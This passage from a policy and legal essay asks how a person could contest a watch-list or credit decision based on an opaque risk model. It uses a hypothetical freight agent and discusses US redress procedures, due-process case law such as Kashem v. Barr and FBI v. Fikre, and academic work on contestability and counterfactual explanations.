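A forum first has to know that a model exists. DHS and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, publish inventories of their uses of AI, but the civilian rules behind these inventories do not cover national security systems. TIDE is classified, so a model used inside it would probably not appear. The watch-list is not classified, so a tool used only on its records might appear. The framework required a yearly inventory of high-impact AI in national security systems, but agencies sent it to the president's national security adviser. The public was to receive a list of the categories that each department had added, a count of waivers, and as much of a yearly oversight report as secrecy allowed.

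The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be a natural forum, because its members can read classified files and it has already studied the watch-list. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member. The board needs three for a quorum, and without a quorum it cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Inspectors general and congressional committees can also see classified material, but they choose their own subjects, and none can order the TSC to take Lenz off the list.

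## What it takes to contest a decision

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it on its merits and have it changed if it is wrong. Contestability gives Lenz a part in the process, whereas a court or an inspector general could question the TSC about his entry without him ever hearing of it.

An explanation can help someone challenge a decision, but it doesn't guarantee a way to do so and isn't always needed. Lenz could receive a perfect explanation of his score and still have nobody to send his objections to. He could also win a challenge without an explanation by showing a reviewer the invoice for the shipping container.

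Recourse means changing oneself to get a better result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse aims at a future decision, while a contest challenges a past one. If a bank refuses Lenz a loan, it might advise him to pay off a credit card and apply again. That advice assumes the refusal was right. For a watch-list entry, recourse would mean telling Lenz to book his flights earlier. An honest man would have to give up a harmless habit, and a bomber could follow the same advice.

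A right to a human decision is also different from a right to contest a decision. A person could decide Lenz's whole case without hearing from him, while an automated system could let him correct his records and then run again. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists human intervention and the right to contest a decision separately.

### From due process to formal definitions

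*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, examines what agencies owe people when software decides their cases. Due process traditionally requires notice and a hearing. A proper notice tells people what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it reaches its decisions. Citron found that benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so nobody could reconstruct why someone had lost their benefits. Officials at hearings also tended to trust the computer, a tendency known as automation bias. She proposed audit trails, training about this bias, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail how far they had relied on the software.

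Courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the person's interest, the errors that extra procedure would prevent, and the government's interests, including cost. Citron argues that this test gives the wrong result for software if a court considers only one case. If an expert charges $200,000 to examine a program and finds a fault that affects 1,000 people, the fee seems absurd when compared with one person's benefits, but it is only $200 for each person helped. Even so, she expected courts to refuse hearings about the No Fly List's software, because experts would be expensive and courts would give great weight to preventing terrorism. She thought an independent board with security clearances might test the system instead, provided it looked at false positives. Otherwise an agency will probably study its software when a terrorist gets through but not when someone is wrongly flagged,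 such as a four-year-old child.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. They classify contest procedures along two axes. The first runs from precise rules ("reply within 30 days") to open standards ("reply within a reasonable time"). The second runs from procedure to substance. A law might only entitle Lenz to a reply, or it might also specify when the agency has to remove him from the list.

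Other researchers treat contestability as a design problem. Marco Almada argued in 2019 that developers should plan for challenges while they build a system. Kars Alfrink and colleagues also want contestability by design, and define it broadly as using human intervention to protect against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions. Huang and Grote object that this definition mixes complaints about one decision with complaints about using the model at all. They define contestability as providing information on which a person can base a demand that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or rerun.

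Huang and Grote distinguish information good enough to start a review (the triggering standard) from information good enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define when a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own principles. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 20 per cent. Lenz, an applicant, would repay his loan, and among people with his true income and debts, 12 per cent default. But his record wrongly includes a bankruptcy, so the bank's model estimates his chance of default at 30 per cent and the bank refuses him.

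| Decision | Rule for refusing | Lenz's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | He will default (*y* = 1) | *y* = 0, so lend |
| Epistemically correct, meaning justified by his true data *x* | *p*(*x*) > 0.20 | *p*(*x*) = 0.12, so lend |
| Actual, using the model's estimate *p̂* and the recorded data *x̃* | *p̂*(*x̃*) > 0.20 | *p̂*(*x̃*) = 0.30, so refuse |

The refusal is normatively contestable because it differs from the decision in the first row, and epistemically contestable because it differs from the decision in the second. A decision can be contestable in one of these ways but not the other. If 25 per cent of people with Lenz's true data defaulted, refusing him would be epistemically correct even though he would have repaid.

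Watch-lists make this distinction more important. The TSC's stated principle is to list people whom officials reasonably suspect, so an innocent man can be on the list even if no one broke the rules. Lenz therefore has to show that the facts do not support the suspicion, which is difficult if he does not know those facts.

### Seven conditions

Following a challenge from beginning to end shows where it could fail, and so what Lenz would need:

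1. **Notice.** He knows that the decision exists and that it concerns him.
2. **Grounds.** He knows the reasons in enough detail to show that they are wrong. "Links to terrorism" is too vague, but "a payment on 3 May to this firm" would do.
3. **Access to the evidence.** He, or someone acting for him, can examine the records and test any model that contributed.
4. **A chance to answer.** He can submit facts and arguments that the reviewer has to consider.
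5. **An independent and competent reviewer.** The reviewer did not make the decision, has nothing to lose by reversing it, and understands how the model goes wrong.
6. **Power to change the result.** The reviewer can order a correction, not just recommend one.
7. **Correction of copies.** The correction reaches every database and agency that received the entry.

The first five develop the traditional requirements of notice and a fair hearing. Florence argued in *Making the No Fly List Fly* that the government owes both to people whom a watch-list keeps from travelling or working. The last two come from what can happen after a successful hearing. Rahinah Ibrahim needed a court order to have Kelley's error traced through other databases.

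A procedure can meet these conditions to different degrees, but strength in one does not always make up for weakness in another. For example, even an excellent reviewer will never see Lenz's case if Lenz does not know he is listed.

### The argument that opacity defeats a challenge

Even a procedure that met every other condition might fail at the second if the entry depended on an opaque model. The argument runs as follows:

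1. To contest a decision, a person must address its grounds.
2. An opaque model gives no grounds that anyone can state.
3. Therefore, the person can only deny the conclusion.

A bare denial rarely achieves much. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a man named Khalid challenged his place on the No Fly List. Among other things, he said that he had no ties to foreign terrorists, did not wish to harm the United States and could not carry out an attack. Several months later the head of the TSA replied that he was "properly included", and withheld further information on security grounds. Nothing in the report suggests that a model was involved, but Lenz would be in a similar position if his only answer to a score of 0.93 was that he was not a terrorist.

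A person can sometimes contest a decision without addressing the grounds for it. A man accused of robbing a bank can prove that he was in hospital that day without knowing why the police suspected him. Such proof is harder to find against a prediction, because Lenz can't have an alibi for something he might do next year. He still has to give the reviewer a reason to change the decision, but it doesn't have to answer the agency's reasons.

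An opaque model can still give grounds, because an agency can disclose the facts that went into it even if nobody can explain how the model combined them. The agency could tell Lenz that the model used his payments to Beirut and his late tickets, that it flags people who score above 0.80, and how often it is wrong about freight agents. Lenz could use these facts to challenge the decision in several ways, without anyone having to understand the calculation.

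### Challenges that leave the model closed

If Lenz can prove that a payment in his record belongs to another Viktor Lenz, the agency can delete it and run the model again. Suppose the score then falls from 0.93 to 0.15. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is correct. The agency could reject this conclusion only by doubting the model it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them try a limited number of alternative inputs.

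The data may be accurate but incomplete. The invoice changes what Lenz's payments mean, even though the record of them is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "overruling evidence" and compare it to the drafts and notes that a student accused of cheating might show a professor. The model cannot process an invoice if it has no input for one, so a person has to judge how much it matters. It is hard for Lenz to guess which of the thousands of facts about his life would help.

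Developers make many choices that the data does not settle, including the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the agency trains 100 such models, and 60 flag Lenz while 40 do not. If the data justifies a flag, 40 models are wrong about him, and otherwise 60 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about him.

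This result holds only if the data are accurate and there is no good reason to prefer the model the agency chose. It makes the flag look much less like a fact about Lenz, though it does not prove that he should be free of suspicion. The agency also could not defend the flag by saying that missing a plotter is worse than flagging an innocent man, because it already allowed for that when it set the threshold that all 100 models use. Agreement between the models would prove less than disagreement, because all 100 could be wrong about Lenz in the same way if they learned from the same bad listings.

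**Poor accuracy for people like him.** A model that is reliable in general may be unreliable for a particular group. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun because he is vegan, since vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has good reason to think he is in the other 5 per cent. Lenz could make the same argument if the model flagged 20 per cent of honest freight agents who work with Beirut, as in the earlier example, but he could learn this only from the agency.

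A person can contest a decision without disputing any fact about themselves, by arguing that the rule behind it should not apply. Colorado's software included a question about whether food stamp applicants were beggars. Citron found that no federal or state policy called for the question, so applicants could object to it. Similarly, if the agency's model counted a January 2025 payment to the Sinaloa cartel's shipping contact as support for a terrorist organisation, Lenz could reply that the cartel had not yet been listed as one.

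The argument from opacity is therefore unsound as a general claim, but it does apply if Lenz's data are correct and complete, all 100 models flag him, and the agency has no test results for freight agents. He would then have to explain why a model flagged an innocent combination of payments and late tickets, and nobody could tell him what about that combination had triggered the flag.

### What a counterfactual explanation can support

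Lenz might learn from a counterfactual explanation that his score would have been 0.25 if he had booked earlier. This may not give him grounds for a challenge, because it may only show that the model makes a mistake on a case close to his.

As an example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a complex decision tree on German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower, so something is wrong with the model. But the mistake may be that it would grant the larger loan, not that it refused the smaller one. The researchers prove similar limits for two other common kinds of explanation.

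Counterfactuals are more useful for contesting discrimination. If changing only Lenz's birthplace would have lowered his score to 0.40, he can object without knowing the correct score. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as booking one day earlier, would also have cleared him.

A counterfactual explanation is sometimes only one part of the case against a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to connect the result with his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support that last point.

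There are also too many possible counterfactuals to disclose them all. A model might reject someone for being neither white nor a man, yet still reject them if only one of those facts changed, so combinations of changes matter too. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations. A decision-maker who discloses only one explanation can choose a harmless one, which is known as explanation hacking. To find errors in a record, Huang and Grote think it is simpler to show people their data and ask whether it is right.

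One proposal is to let people choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The limit is necessary because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because Huang and Grote set a lower standard. Evidence of a mistake close to Lenz's case might be a good reason to open a review, even if it is a poor reason to remove him from the list without a review.

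### Does the decision have to be human?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against requiring that a human make at least the final decision, a requirement many people would add to the seven conditions. He notes that people already shape every machine decision by choosing the design and the training data. A right to a human decision would therefore have to mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified someone.

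Huq finds no general justification for requiring a human decision. He writes that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do, and that human minds are opaque too. Being judged by a machine may also be less humiliating than having one's failings examined by a powerful stranger who may dislike one's appearance.

His most important objection is that human review can make the whole system worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that their changes to risk scores made the predictions less accurate. Appeals can also help the wrong people. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who object to grades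 their children deserved and persuade fallible teachers to raise them.

Huq discusses a case that seems to count against him. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when, in the words of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq calls the story troubling but thinks it can mislead, because what matters is the mix of errors across all cases. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would cover due process, privacy and equality. A model is usually called well calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the people it rates at 10 per cent risk turn out to have the property it predicts.

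Some critics reject the trade. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not have to give up basic rights because a calculation predicts they would be better off. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, although they agree with Huq that people often review algorithms badly.

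More directly, Huq's evidence concerns people who mostly judged the same kind of case again, with more discretion, whereas Catherine Taylor's helper found out that a record was wrong. A reviewer who receives Lenz's invoice also has information that the model lacked and that no improvement to the model would have supplied. In simple cases, a right to contest could even work without a human decision, because software could delete the false bankruptcy and recalculate the risk.

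Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the decision-maker interprets the evidence perfectly. But the proof counts all mistakes equally, which works only if the threshold for a decision is 50 per cent. Suppose an agency flags anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a plotter, and 300 travellers each have a 5 per cent chance. It flags nobody and misses about 15 plotters. New evidence then shows that 100 of the travellers have a 15 per cent chance and the other 200 have none. The agency now flags all 100, including about 85 innocent people. It makes more mistakes than before, but would consider the result an improvement because it no longer misses any plotters.

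More evidence therefore serves the agency's priorities without necessarily protecting innocent people. Letting Lenz choose what to submit protects him better, but it also helps anyone with a good lawyer or a forged invoice. Huq is right that appeals alone will not produce an accurate list, and someone also needs to check how the model treats people who never appeal. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests that groups should also have a right to contest AI systems, which would suit an error affecting freight agents in general.

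Huq's alternative is hard to apply to watch-lists, because an agency that rarely learns who was a terrorist cannot tell whether its model is well calibrated. Huq would not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. This gives him a strong reason to keep models out of listing decisions altogether.

### The same mistake at a bank and on a watch-list

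Suppose a bank and an agency use equally opaque models, and both confuse Lenz the freight agent with another Viktor Lenz. The bank refuses the freight agent a loan because its record contains the other man's bankruptcy, while the agency puts him on the Selectee List because its record contains the other man's telephone call to a bomb-maker.

| Condition | The loan | The watch-list entry |
|---|---|---|
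| Notice | The bank writes to refuse him | He notices only that officials keep searching him |
| Grounds | The letter mentions a bankruptcy | Officials will not confirm that he is listed |
| Access to the evidence | He asks for his file and sees the wrong date of birth | The record of the call is classified |
| A chance to answer | He sends a court certificate that he has never been bankrupt | He can write that he is not a terrorist, but does not know that he should mention the call |
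| Reviewer | A loan officer who did not handle the application, with a regulator to complain to | An official in the government that listed him, who may take the blame if he attacks someone |
| Power to change the result | The officer reruns the model, gets 12 per cent and approves the loan | The official could remove him, but sees no reason to |
| Correction of copies | The credit agency that supplied the record corrects it | Nobody corrects the copies, because nobody has found the mistake |

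Lenz got his loan even though the bank's model stayed opaque. He needed to know only that the model had used a bankruptcy, not how it turned that bankruptcy into a 30 per cent risk. With the watch-list, secrecy blocked his challenge before the model's opacity could matter.

Banks also have a reason to listen, since they lose money by turning away people who would repay. The agency gains little by clearing Lenz and would find it harder to confirm that clearing him was right. Even if it disclosed everything, he would probably find its decision harder to contest than the bank's.

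But secrecy can also keep the mistake from being corrected, which is worse than slowing Lenz down. The agency's reviewer knows about the call but doesn't know that there are two men called Viktor Lenz. Lenz has received the other man's post for years, but he doesn't know about the call. Either of them could clear up the mistake in a minute with the other's information. The agency can reply that if it had the right man, telling him about the call would warn him that someone was listening.

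## Challenging a listing in the United States

The US government tells a few people that they are on the watch-list, and sometimes roughly why. They must be US persons on the No Fly List whom an airline has denied boarding. Everyone else who complains gets a reply that neither confirms nor denies a listing.

Lenz would not qualify, because he is a foreigner on the Selectee List. To show the most that the procedure offers, suppose he has become an American citizen, the TSC has moved him to the No Fly List, and an airline has just turned him away at the gate.

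### From a complaint to a final order

Lenz starts by applying to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which the TSA runs. If the complaint concerns the watch-list, DHS TRIP passes it to the TSC, which checks the entry with the agencies responsible for it. Lenz can attach documents, but he has to guess what they should disprove.

Most complaints end at this stage. If officials have confused a traveller with someone on the list, the TSA adds the traveller to its "Cleared List" and issues a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights. This should work well for the other Viktor Lenz. An American on the Selectee List may get a letter stating that the government has made any necessary changes, without learning whether it changed anything.

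Because Lenz is on the No Fly List, DHS TRIP tells him so and explains how to ask for more information. Judge Raymond Fisher's opinion in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) describes the next step, Stage Two. DHS TRIP sends Lenz a second letter identifying the No Fly criterion he allegedly meets. The letter may include an unclassified summary of the evidence, depending on how much officials think they can safely disclose. Lenz can then respond and ask for further review.

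In Stage Three, the TSC reviews his answer and makes a recommendation, but the head of the TSA decides. The TSA can return the case to the TSC, keep Lenz on the No Fly List, move him to a lower part of the watch-list, or remove him. Its final order gives reasons only as far as security allows. Lenz can then ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

He cannot know how long any of this will take. In August 2025, redress still had no overall deadline, and GAO had recommended that the TSC and the NCTC develop one. It had also asked several agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, to monitor how long they spent on inquiries. Agencies had fully carried out only one of GAO's 24 recommendations. Bennie Thompson, one of the members of Congress who had requested GAO's work, then introduced the *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives, which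 sent it to committee.

### Who gets off the list

U.S. persons sent DHS TRIP about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. The vast majority had nothing to do with the watch-list. Many travellers, for example, had been picked at random for a search. GAO found that 289 inquiries concerned the list, of which 268 came from people who were on it and 21 from people whom officials had mistaken for someone else.

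| Result of the inquiry | People | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 64% |
| Removed from the watch-list | 88 | 33% |
| Moved to a lower part of it | 9 | 3% |

A third of these people came off the list after a new review of their entries. If the same share applied to all of the nearly 6,000 U.S. persons on the list in 2024, almost 2,000 would be due for removal. The real share may be lower, because people who think they are innocent are probably more likely to apply. Not every removal corrected an original mistake. TSC officials told GAO that someone may belong on the list at first and later cut ties with a suspect.

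The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that about 68 per cent of cases eligible for the later stages went on to Stage Two. Of those, 17 per cent reached Stage Three, or about 12 per cent of all eligible cases. By April 2024, no Stage Three case had led to the person being removed or moved to a lower part of the list. However, of the 18 U.S. persons on the No Fly List who applied in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the government removed eight during the process.

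Redress does get people off the No Fly List, though apparently not through the final appeal. Comparing the board's figures with GAO's suggests roughly when these removals happen. GAO counted nine U.S. persons who had asked why they were on the list. By the end of September 2023, the government had downgraded one, and the other eight were still waiting. The two counts cover almost the same months. If they also cover the same people, at least seven of the board's eight removals came either before the person asked for reasons or after GAO stopped counting.

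This suggests that a complaint works mainly by making officials reopen a file, and they then find that the information is old, wrong or too weak. Most of the 88 people who came off the wider list could not have rebutted the case against them, because nobody had told them what it was.

The figures do not show that answering is useless, though. Sending a copy of a passport at the start can clear up a case of mistaken identity. The people who reach Stage Three may also be mainly those against whom the government has the strongest evidence, since it has already removed others. To tell these explanations apart, agencies would have to record why they removed each person and whether anything that person sent in affected the decision.

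The board's totals are also hard to combine because they cover different groups. One part of its report lists nine watch-listed people among 370 complainants, and another lists 99 watch-listed U.S. persons. The 268 people in GAO's data and the 18 on the No Fly List are also different groups. Dividing the removals from one count by the total from another would produce a meaningless success rate.

### How listed Americans came to get a letter

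Before 2015, even an American on the No Fly List received only a letter saying that the review was complete. Several courts found this procedure unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016).

The most important of these cases was *Latif v. Holder*. Ten people sued in 2010 after airlines refused to let them board. The parties spent the first two years disputing which court could hear the case. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, ruled that the procedure violated due process. The government responded by creating the present stages, and told several plaintiffs that they were not on the No Fly List.

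The four remaining plaintiffs, all American citizens, appealed in *Kashem v. Barr* and lost in October 2019. According to the ACLU (2019), which represented them, the government had never charged any of them with a crime, and each had by then been unable to fly for more than nine years.

In fairly detailed letters to three of the men, the government alleged that two had trained with militants in Somalia and that the third had distributed an extremist cleric's lectures and said he was willing to fight American forces in Iraq. Its letter to the fourth man gave only one reason, "concerns about the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. All four disputed their listings, but none sent evidence, and the acting head of the TSA kept them on the list. Fisher stressed that no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

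### Weighing a traveller's liberty against security

To decide whether the new procedure was fair enough, the appeals court used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case from 1976 about disability benefits. This is the balancing test that Citron thought courts would misapply to software. A court considers:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take this interest away, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
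3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

The test has no formula and assigns no weights. In practice, a person challenging a listing has to propose a particular safeguard and persuade the court that it would prevent enough mistakes to be worth the burden.

In *Kashem*, both sides had a strong interest. The plaintiffs had been separated from spouses and children for long periods, had lost jobs, and had missed medical care, weddings and funerals. The government was trying to prevent terrorism and protect its secrets. The result therefore depended on the second factor, and the court considered the safeguards the plaintiffs wanted.

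| Safeguard requested | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence of a threat, instead of reasonable suspicion | Not required |
| All the reasons for the listing | Required, unless a reason is classified and there is no safe way to share even part of it |
| The evidence itself, not a summary | Generally required for unclassified evidence; the same exception applies to classified evidence |
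| Evidence in the person's favour | Covered by the same presumption of disclosure |
| A live hearing with witnesses to question | Not required for these plaintiffs, but possible in another case |
| A lawyer with a security clearance who can read the secret evidence | Allowed where appropriate, but not required here |

Fisher admitted that the government had found no precedent for using reasonable suspicion as the standard of proof for so severe a restriction. Police may stop a person in the street on that basis, but only briefly, whereas a No Fly listing has no end date. The plaintiffs also pointed out that the standard lets officials list someone they think is probably harmless. The court nevertheless accepted the standard because Congress had told the TSA to stop passengers who "may be" a threat.

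The court adopted a stricter rule on withholding reasons and evidence, but the plaintiffs still lost. Officials who withhold something must tell the court what it is, why they withheld it and why no less drastic measure would suffice, and judges should examine the explanation critically. After reading the secret files, the court concluded that any failure to disclose more had made no difference to these four men. It noted that the government had not withheld "the sole or predominant reason" for their listings.

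That is hard to reconcile with the case of the man who had travelled to Yemen, who received no summary of the evidence. The judges read the file and were satisfied that officials could not safely have told him more, partly because disclosure might have exposed cooperating witnesses. They may well have been right, but he had to answer a case he had never seen, and the judges relied only on the government's documents when they decided that seeing it would not have helped him.

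### The attack on untested predictions

A No Fly listing requires officials to predict terrorism, and the plaintiffs also argued that no known behavioural signs make such predictions reliable. They submitted statements from James Austin, a sociologist who studies risk assessment in criminal justice, and Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist who had advised intelligence agencies. Neither knew of any method that could reliably predict terrorist activity, and they thought the redress procedure was too inaccurate to prevent many mistakes.

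The government's *Redacted Public Brief for Appellees* (2018) argued that due process does not forbid predictive judgements. Fisher rejected the claim that prediction made the No Fly criteria too vague, relying on two earlier Supreme Court cases. One allowed judges to detain juveniles who posed a serious risk of committing a crime before their next hearing, and the other allowed Texas juries to consider a murderer's future dangerousness before a death sentence.

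The plaintiffs argued that those cases differed from theirs in three ways. The people in them had already been convicted, or a judge had found probable cause against them. They had lawyers, hearings and access to the evidence. Courts also had decades of experience with that kind of prediction, while the government had identified no reliable indicators for terrorism.

These are good points, and the court did not really dispute them. It said they concerned the fairness of the procedure and the correctness of the listings more than vagueness. But its summary of its procedural rulings does not address the accuracy of the predictions, and it held that the trial court had no power to decide whether the listings were correct. The plaintiffs therefore got no ruling on whether anyone can do what the No Fly criteria require of officials.

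Austin and Sageman could say only that they knew of no reliable method. If an agency used a model, an expert could test that specific method, and the agency might have its own figures on false positives. This risk of error falls under the second *Mathews* factor. A plaintiff who could show that the model flags 20 per cent of honest freight agents would have much stronger evidence than the plaintiffs in *Kashem* had.

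That evidence would be difficult to obtain, partly because of a change the government made in 2015. Until then, the TSC had the final say on removals from the No Fly List, and a person could challenge a listing in an ordinary trial court. Now the TSA has the final say, and under federal law, challenges to TSA orders go directly to an appeals court. That court reviews the file that the head of the TSA had, instead of holding a trial. Ibrahim's lawyers discovered Kelley's mistake by questioning him under oath, which they could do because her case was in a trial court. Lenz could still go to a trial court to complain about the procedure, but not to claim that his own listing was wrong.

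### People the test never reaches

Most listed people are not on the No Fly List, and for them the main question is whether due process applies at all. In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 American citizens challenged the wider, central watch-list after repeated searches and delays. They won in 2019 in the Eastern District of Virginia. According to the Federalist Society's *Watching the Terror Watchlist*, this was the first district court ruling that the central watch-list's procedures violated due process.

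The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 2021. It held that delays and searches at airports and borders had not deprived the plaintiffs of a liberty that the Constitution protects. It also held that the government had not damaged their reputations in the way the law requires, since it does not publish the list. Without such a loss, a court has no private interest to weigh under the first *Mathews* factor, so it does not need to consider how often the procedure goes wrong.

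This means that Lenz, as a Selectee, could face an unreliable model, a careless reviewer and no explanation, and still have no due process claim based on the searches alone. Oddly, he would have a right to fair procedures if the TSC then moved him to the No Fly List because of the same score. Governments search travellers for many reasons and could not hold a hearing about each search. That is a reasonable defence of the ruling for one search, but less so when an entry leads officials to search the same person for years.

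People have continued to sue. In 2025 the Eastern District of Virginia opened its decision in *Abu Irshaid v. Garland* by describing the case as the latest in a long line across the country. In Maryland, *Jardaneh v. Bondi* began in 2018. In its *Defendants' Omnibus Motion to Dismiss*, the government asked the judge there to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and to let it file material that the judge would read in private and the plaintiffs would not see. As in *Kashem*, the judge may therefore use more secret evidence to decide a complaint about secret evidence.

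### When the government removes the plaintiff

A lawsuit can get someone off the list without a ruling. According to GAO, when the TSC learns that a person who has applied for redress is also suing, its informal policy is to ask the relevant agencies to send any updates within 10 days. The agencies may then find that the person no longer meets the criteria. By contrast, they had no overall deadline for answering an ordinary complaint.

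The government can then argue that the case is moot, meaning that a court has nothing left to decide. It tried this with Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who had emigrated from Sudan. According to the law firm Dorsey (2024), Fikre alleged that officials had put him on the No Fly List after he refused to inform on members of his religious community. He also claimed that they had discriminated against him because of his race, origins and religion. The government took him off the list in 2016, during his lawsuit, and a district court dismissed the case, according to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024).

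The Supreme Court unanimously allowed Fikre's lawsuit to continue in March 2024. Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*, explains that a defendant who stops the conduct at issue has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not happen again. Otherwise, the defendant could stop, have the case dismissed, and start again. The government had promised not to put Fikre back on the list based on "currently available information". Justice Neil Gorsuch found this insufficient because the promise covered only what Fikre had already done, leaving officials free to relist him if he later did something similar.

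The government also warned that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified information. The Court rejected this argument, although Gorsuch called the judgment "a provisional one", as The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports. The government could still try to prove that the case was moot. The ruling let Fikre argue that his listing was unlawful, but no court had found that it was.

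A promise about current information would protect Lenz even less if the listing depended on a model. He will return to Beirut for work next month. Each trip adds new data, and each retraining may change the model's output on the old data. The agency could therefore list him again the next time he buys a ticket late, without breaking its promise.

### The case for silence

Officials neither confirm nor deny that someone is listed, partly to avoid alerting suspects. According to government documents that GAO cites, an answer could also reveal the sources and methods behind an investigation.

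The policy of sending an uninformative letter has to cover innocent people too. If officials told people when they were not on the list, a refusal to answer would reveal that someone was on it. A terrorist group could then have ten members apply and send one who was not listed. This is the best argument for sending everyone the same letter, and it holds even if officials are wrong about a particular person.

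Courts have also recognised that sharing secrets with even a few people is dangerous. In *Kashem*, Fisher cited a case in which disclosure to a small number of lawyers had led to military secrets being exposed.

The oversight board's Republican member, Beth Williams, dissented from its watch-list report. The report is dated 23 January 2025. According to The Record, the White House had given the board's three Democratic members until that day to resign or be dismissed.

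The argument for refusing to tell people whether they are listed is weakest for those who already know or can guess. Once an airline refuses to board passengers on the No Fly List, they know most of what a letter would tell them. This helps explain why the government can confirm the status of the Americans it considers most dangerous while refusing to do so for Selectees. But someone searched on every trip for three years will also guess their status. The government can reply that a guess is less useful to a terrorist than an official answer, because officials also search people at random.

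It also matters whether officials are hiding the listing itself or the reasons for it. When the TSA denies someone a transport worker's credential, it may send a summary of the derogatory information without confirming that the person is on the watch-list. Officials evidently believe they can sometimes disclose an allegation safely while keeping the listing secret. The same kind of summary could help a Selectee who receives only a standard letter.

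Some mistakes could be corrected without revealing anything about an applicant if DHS TRIP asked everyone the same questions, including whether they know of anyone they have been mistaken for. The freight agent would mention the other Viktor Lenz, whose post he keeps receiving, and the reviewer could compare the two men without telling him about the call to the bomb-maker.

### A letter about a score

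Suppose Lenz is an American on the No Fly List who has reached Stage Two, and his nomination rests almost entirely on the score of 0.93. Officials have to decide what to put in the unclassified summary.

| What the summary might contain | What Lenz could do in reply |
|---|---|
| Concerns about his travel and payments | Deny that he is a terrorist and guess which trip or payment matters |
| The payments to the Beirut shipping firm and the dates of his late tickets | Send the invoice and a letter from his employer |
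| The same facts, and that software found the combination similar to the records of known suspects | Argue as well that many honest freight agents have the same habits |
| All of this, with the score, the threshold and the error rate for freight agents | Challenge the model's reliability for people like him |

The first version would be about as informative as the letter about Yemen. The second would help Lenz far more and might do the government little harm, since he already knows whom he paid and when he bought his tickets. Officials could object that it would teach travellers to book earlier. The second version could still mislead Lenz, because he might explain every payment and every ticket and the reviewer might keep him on the list because of a combination that nobody had mentioned to him.

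Lenz has a reasonable argument under *Kashem* for the third version. If the score is the predominant reason for the listing, the government would be withholding that reason, which Fisher said had not happened to the plaintiffs in that case. The government could still keep the score secret if it were classified and could not be shared safely, but a court could not so easily conclude that disclosure would have made no difference.

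He could also argue that the score does not meet the standard for listing. Fisher described the No Fly criteria as depending on "articulable, concrete intelligence". The government would probably answer that the payments and tickets are concrete facts and that the model only helped officials see their importance. The court would then have to decide whether those facts are suspicious without the score, and in Lenz's case they are not.

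The American Lenz meets some of the conditions for contesting a decision fairly well. He has notice, he can send an answer, and the head of the TSA has the power to remove him from the list. Whether he knows the grounds depends on which summary he gets. Neither he nor anyone acting for him has access to the model.

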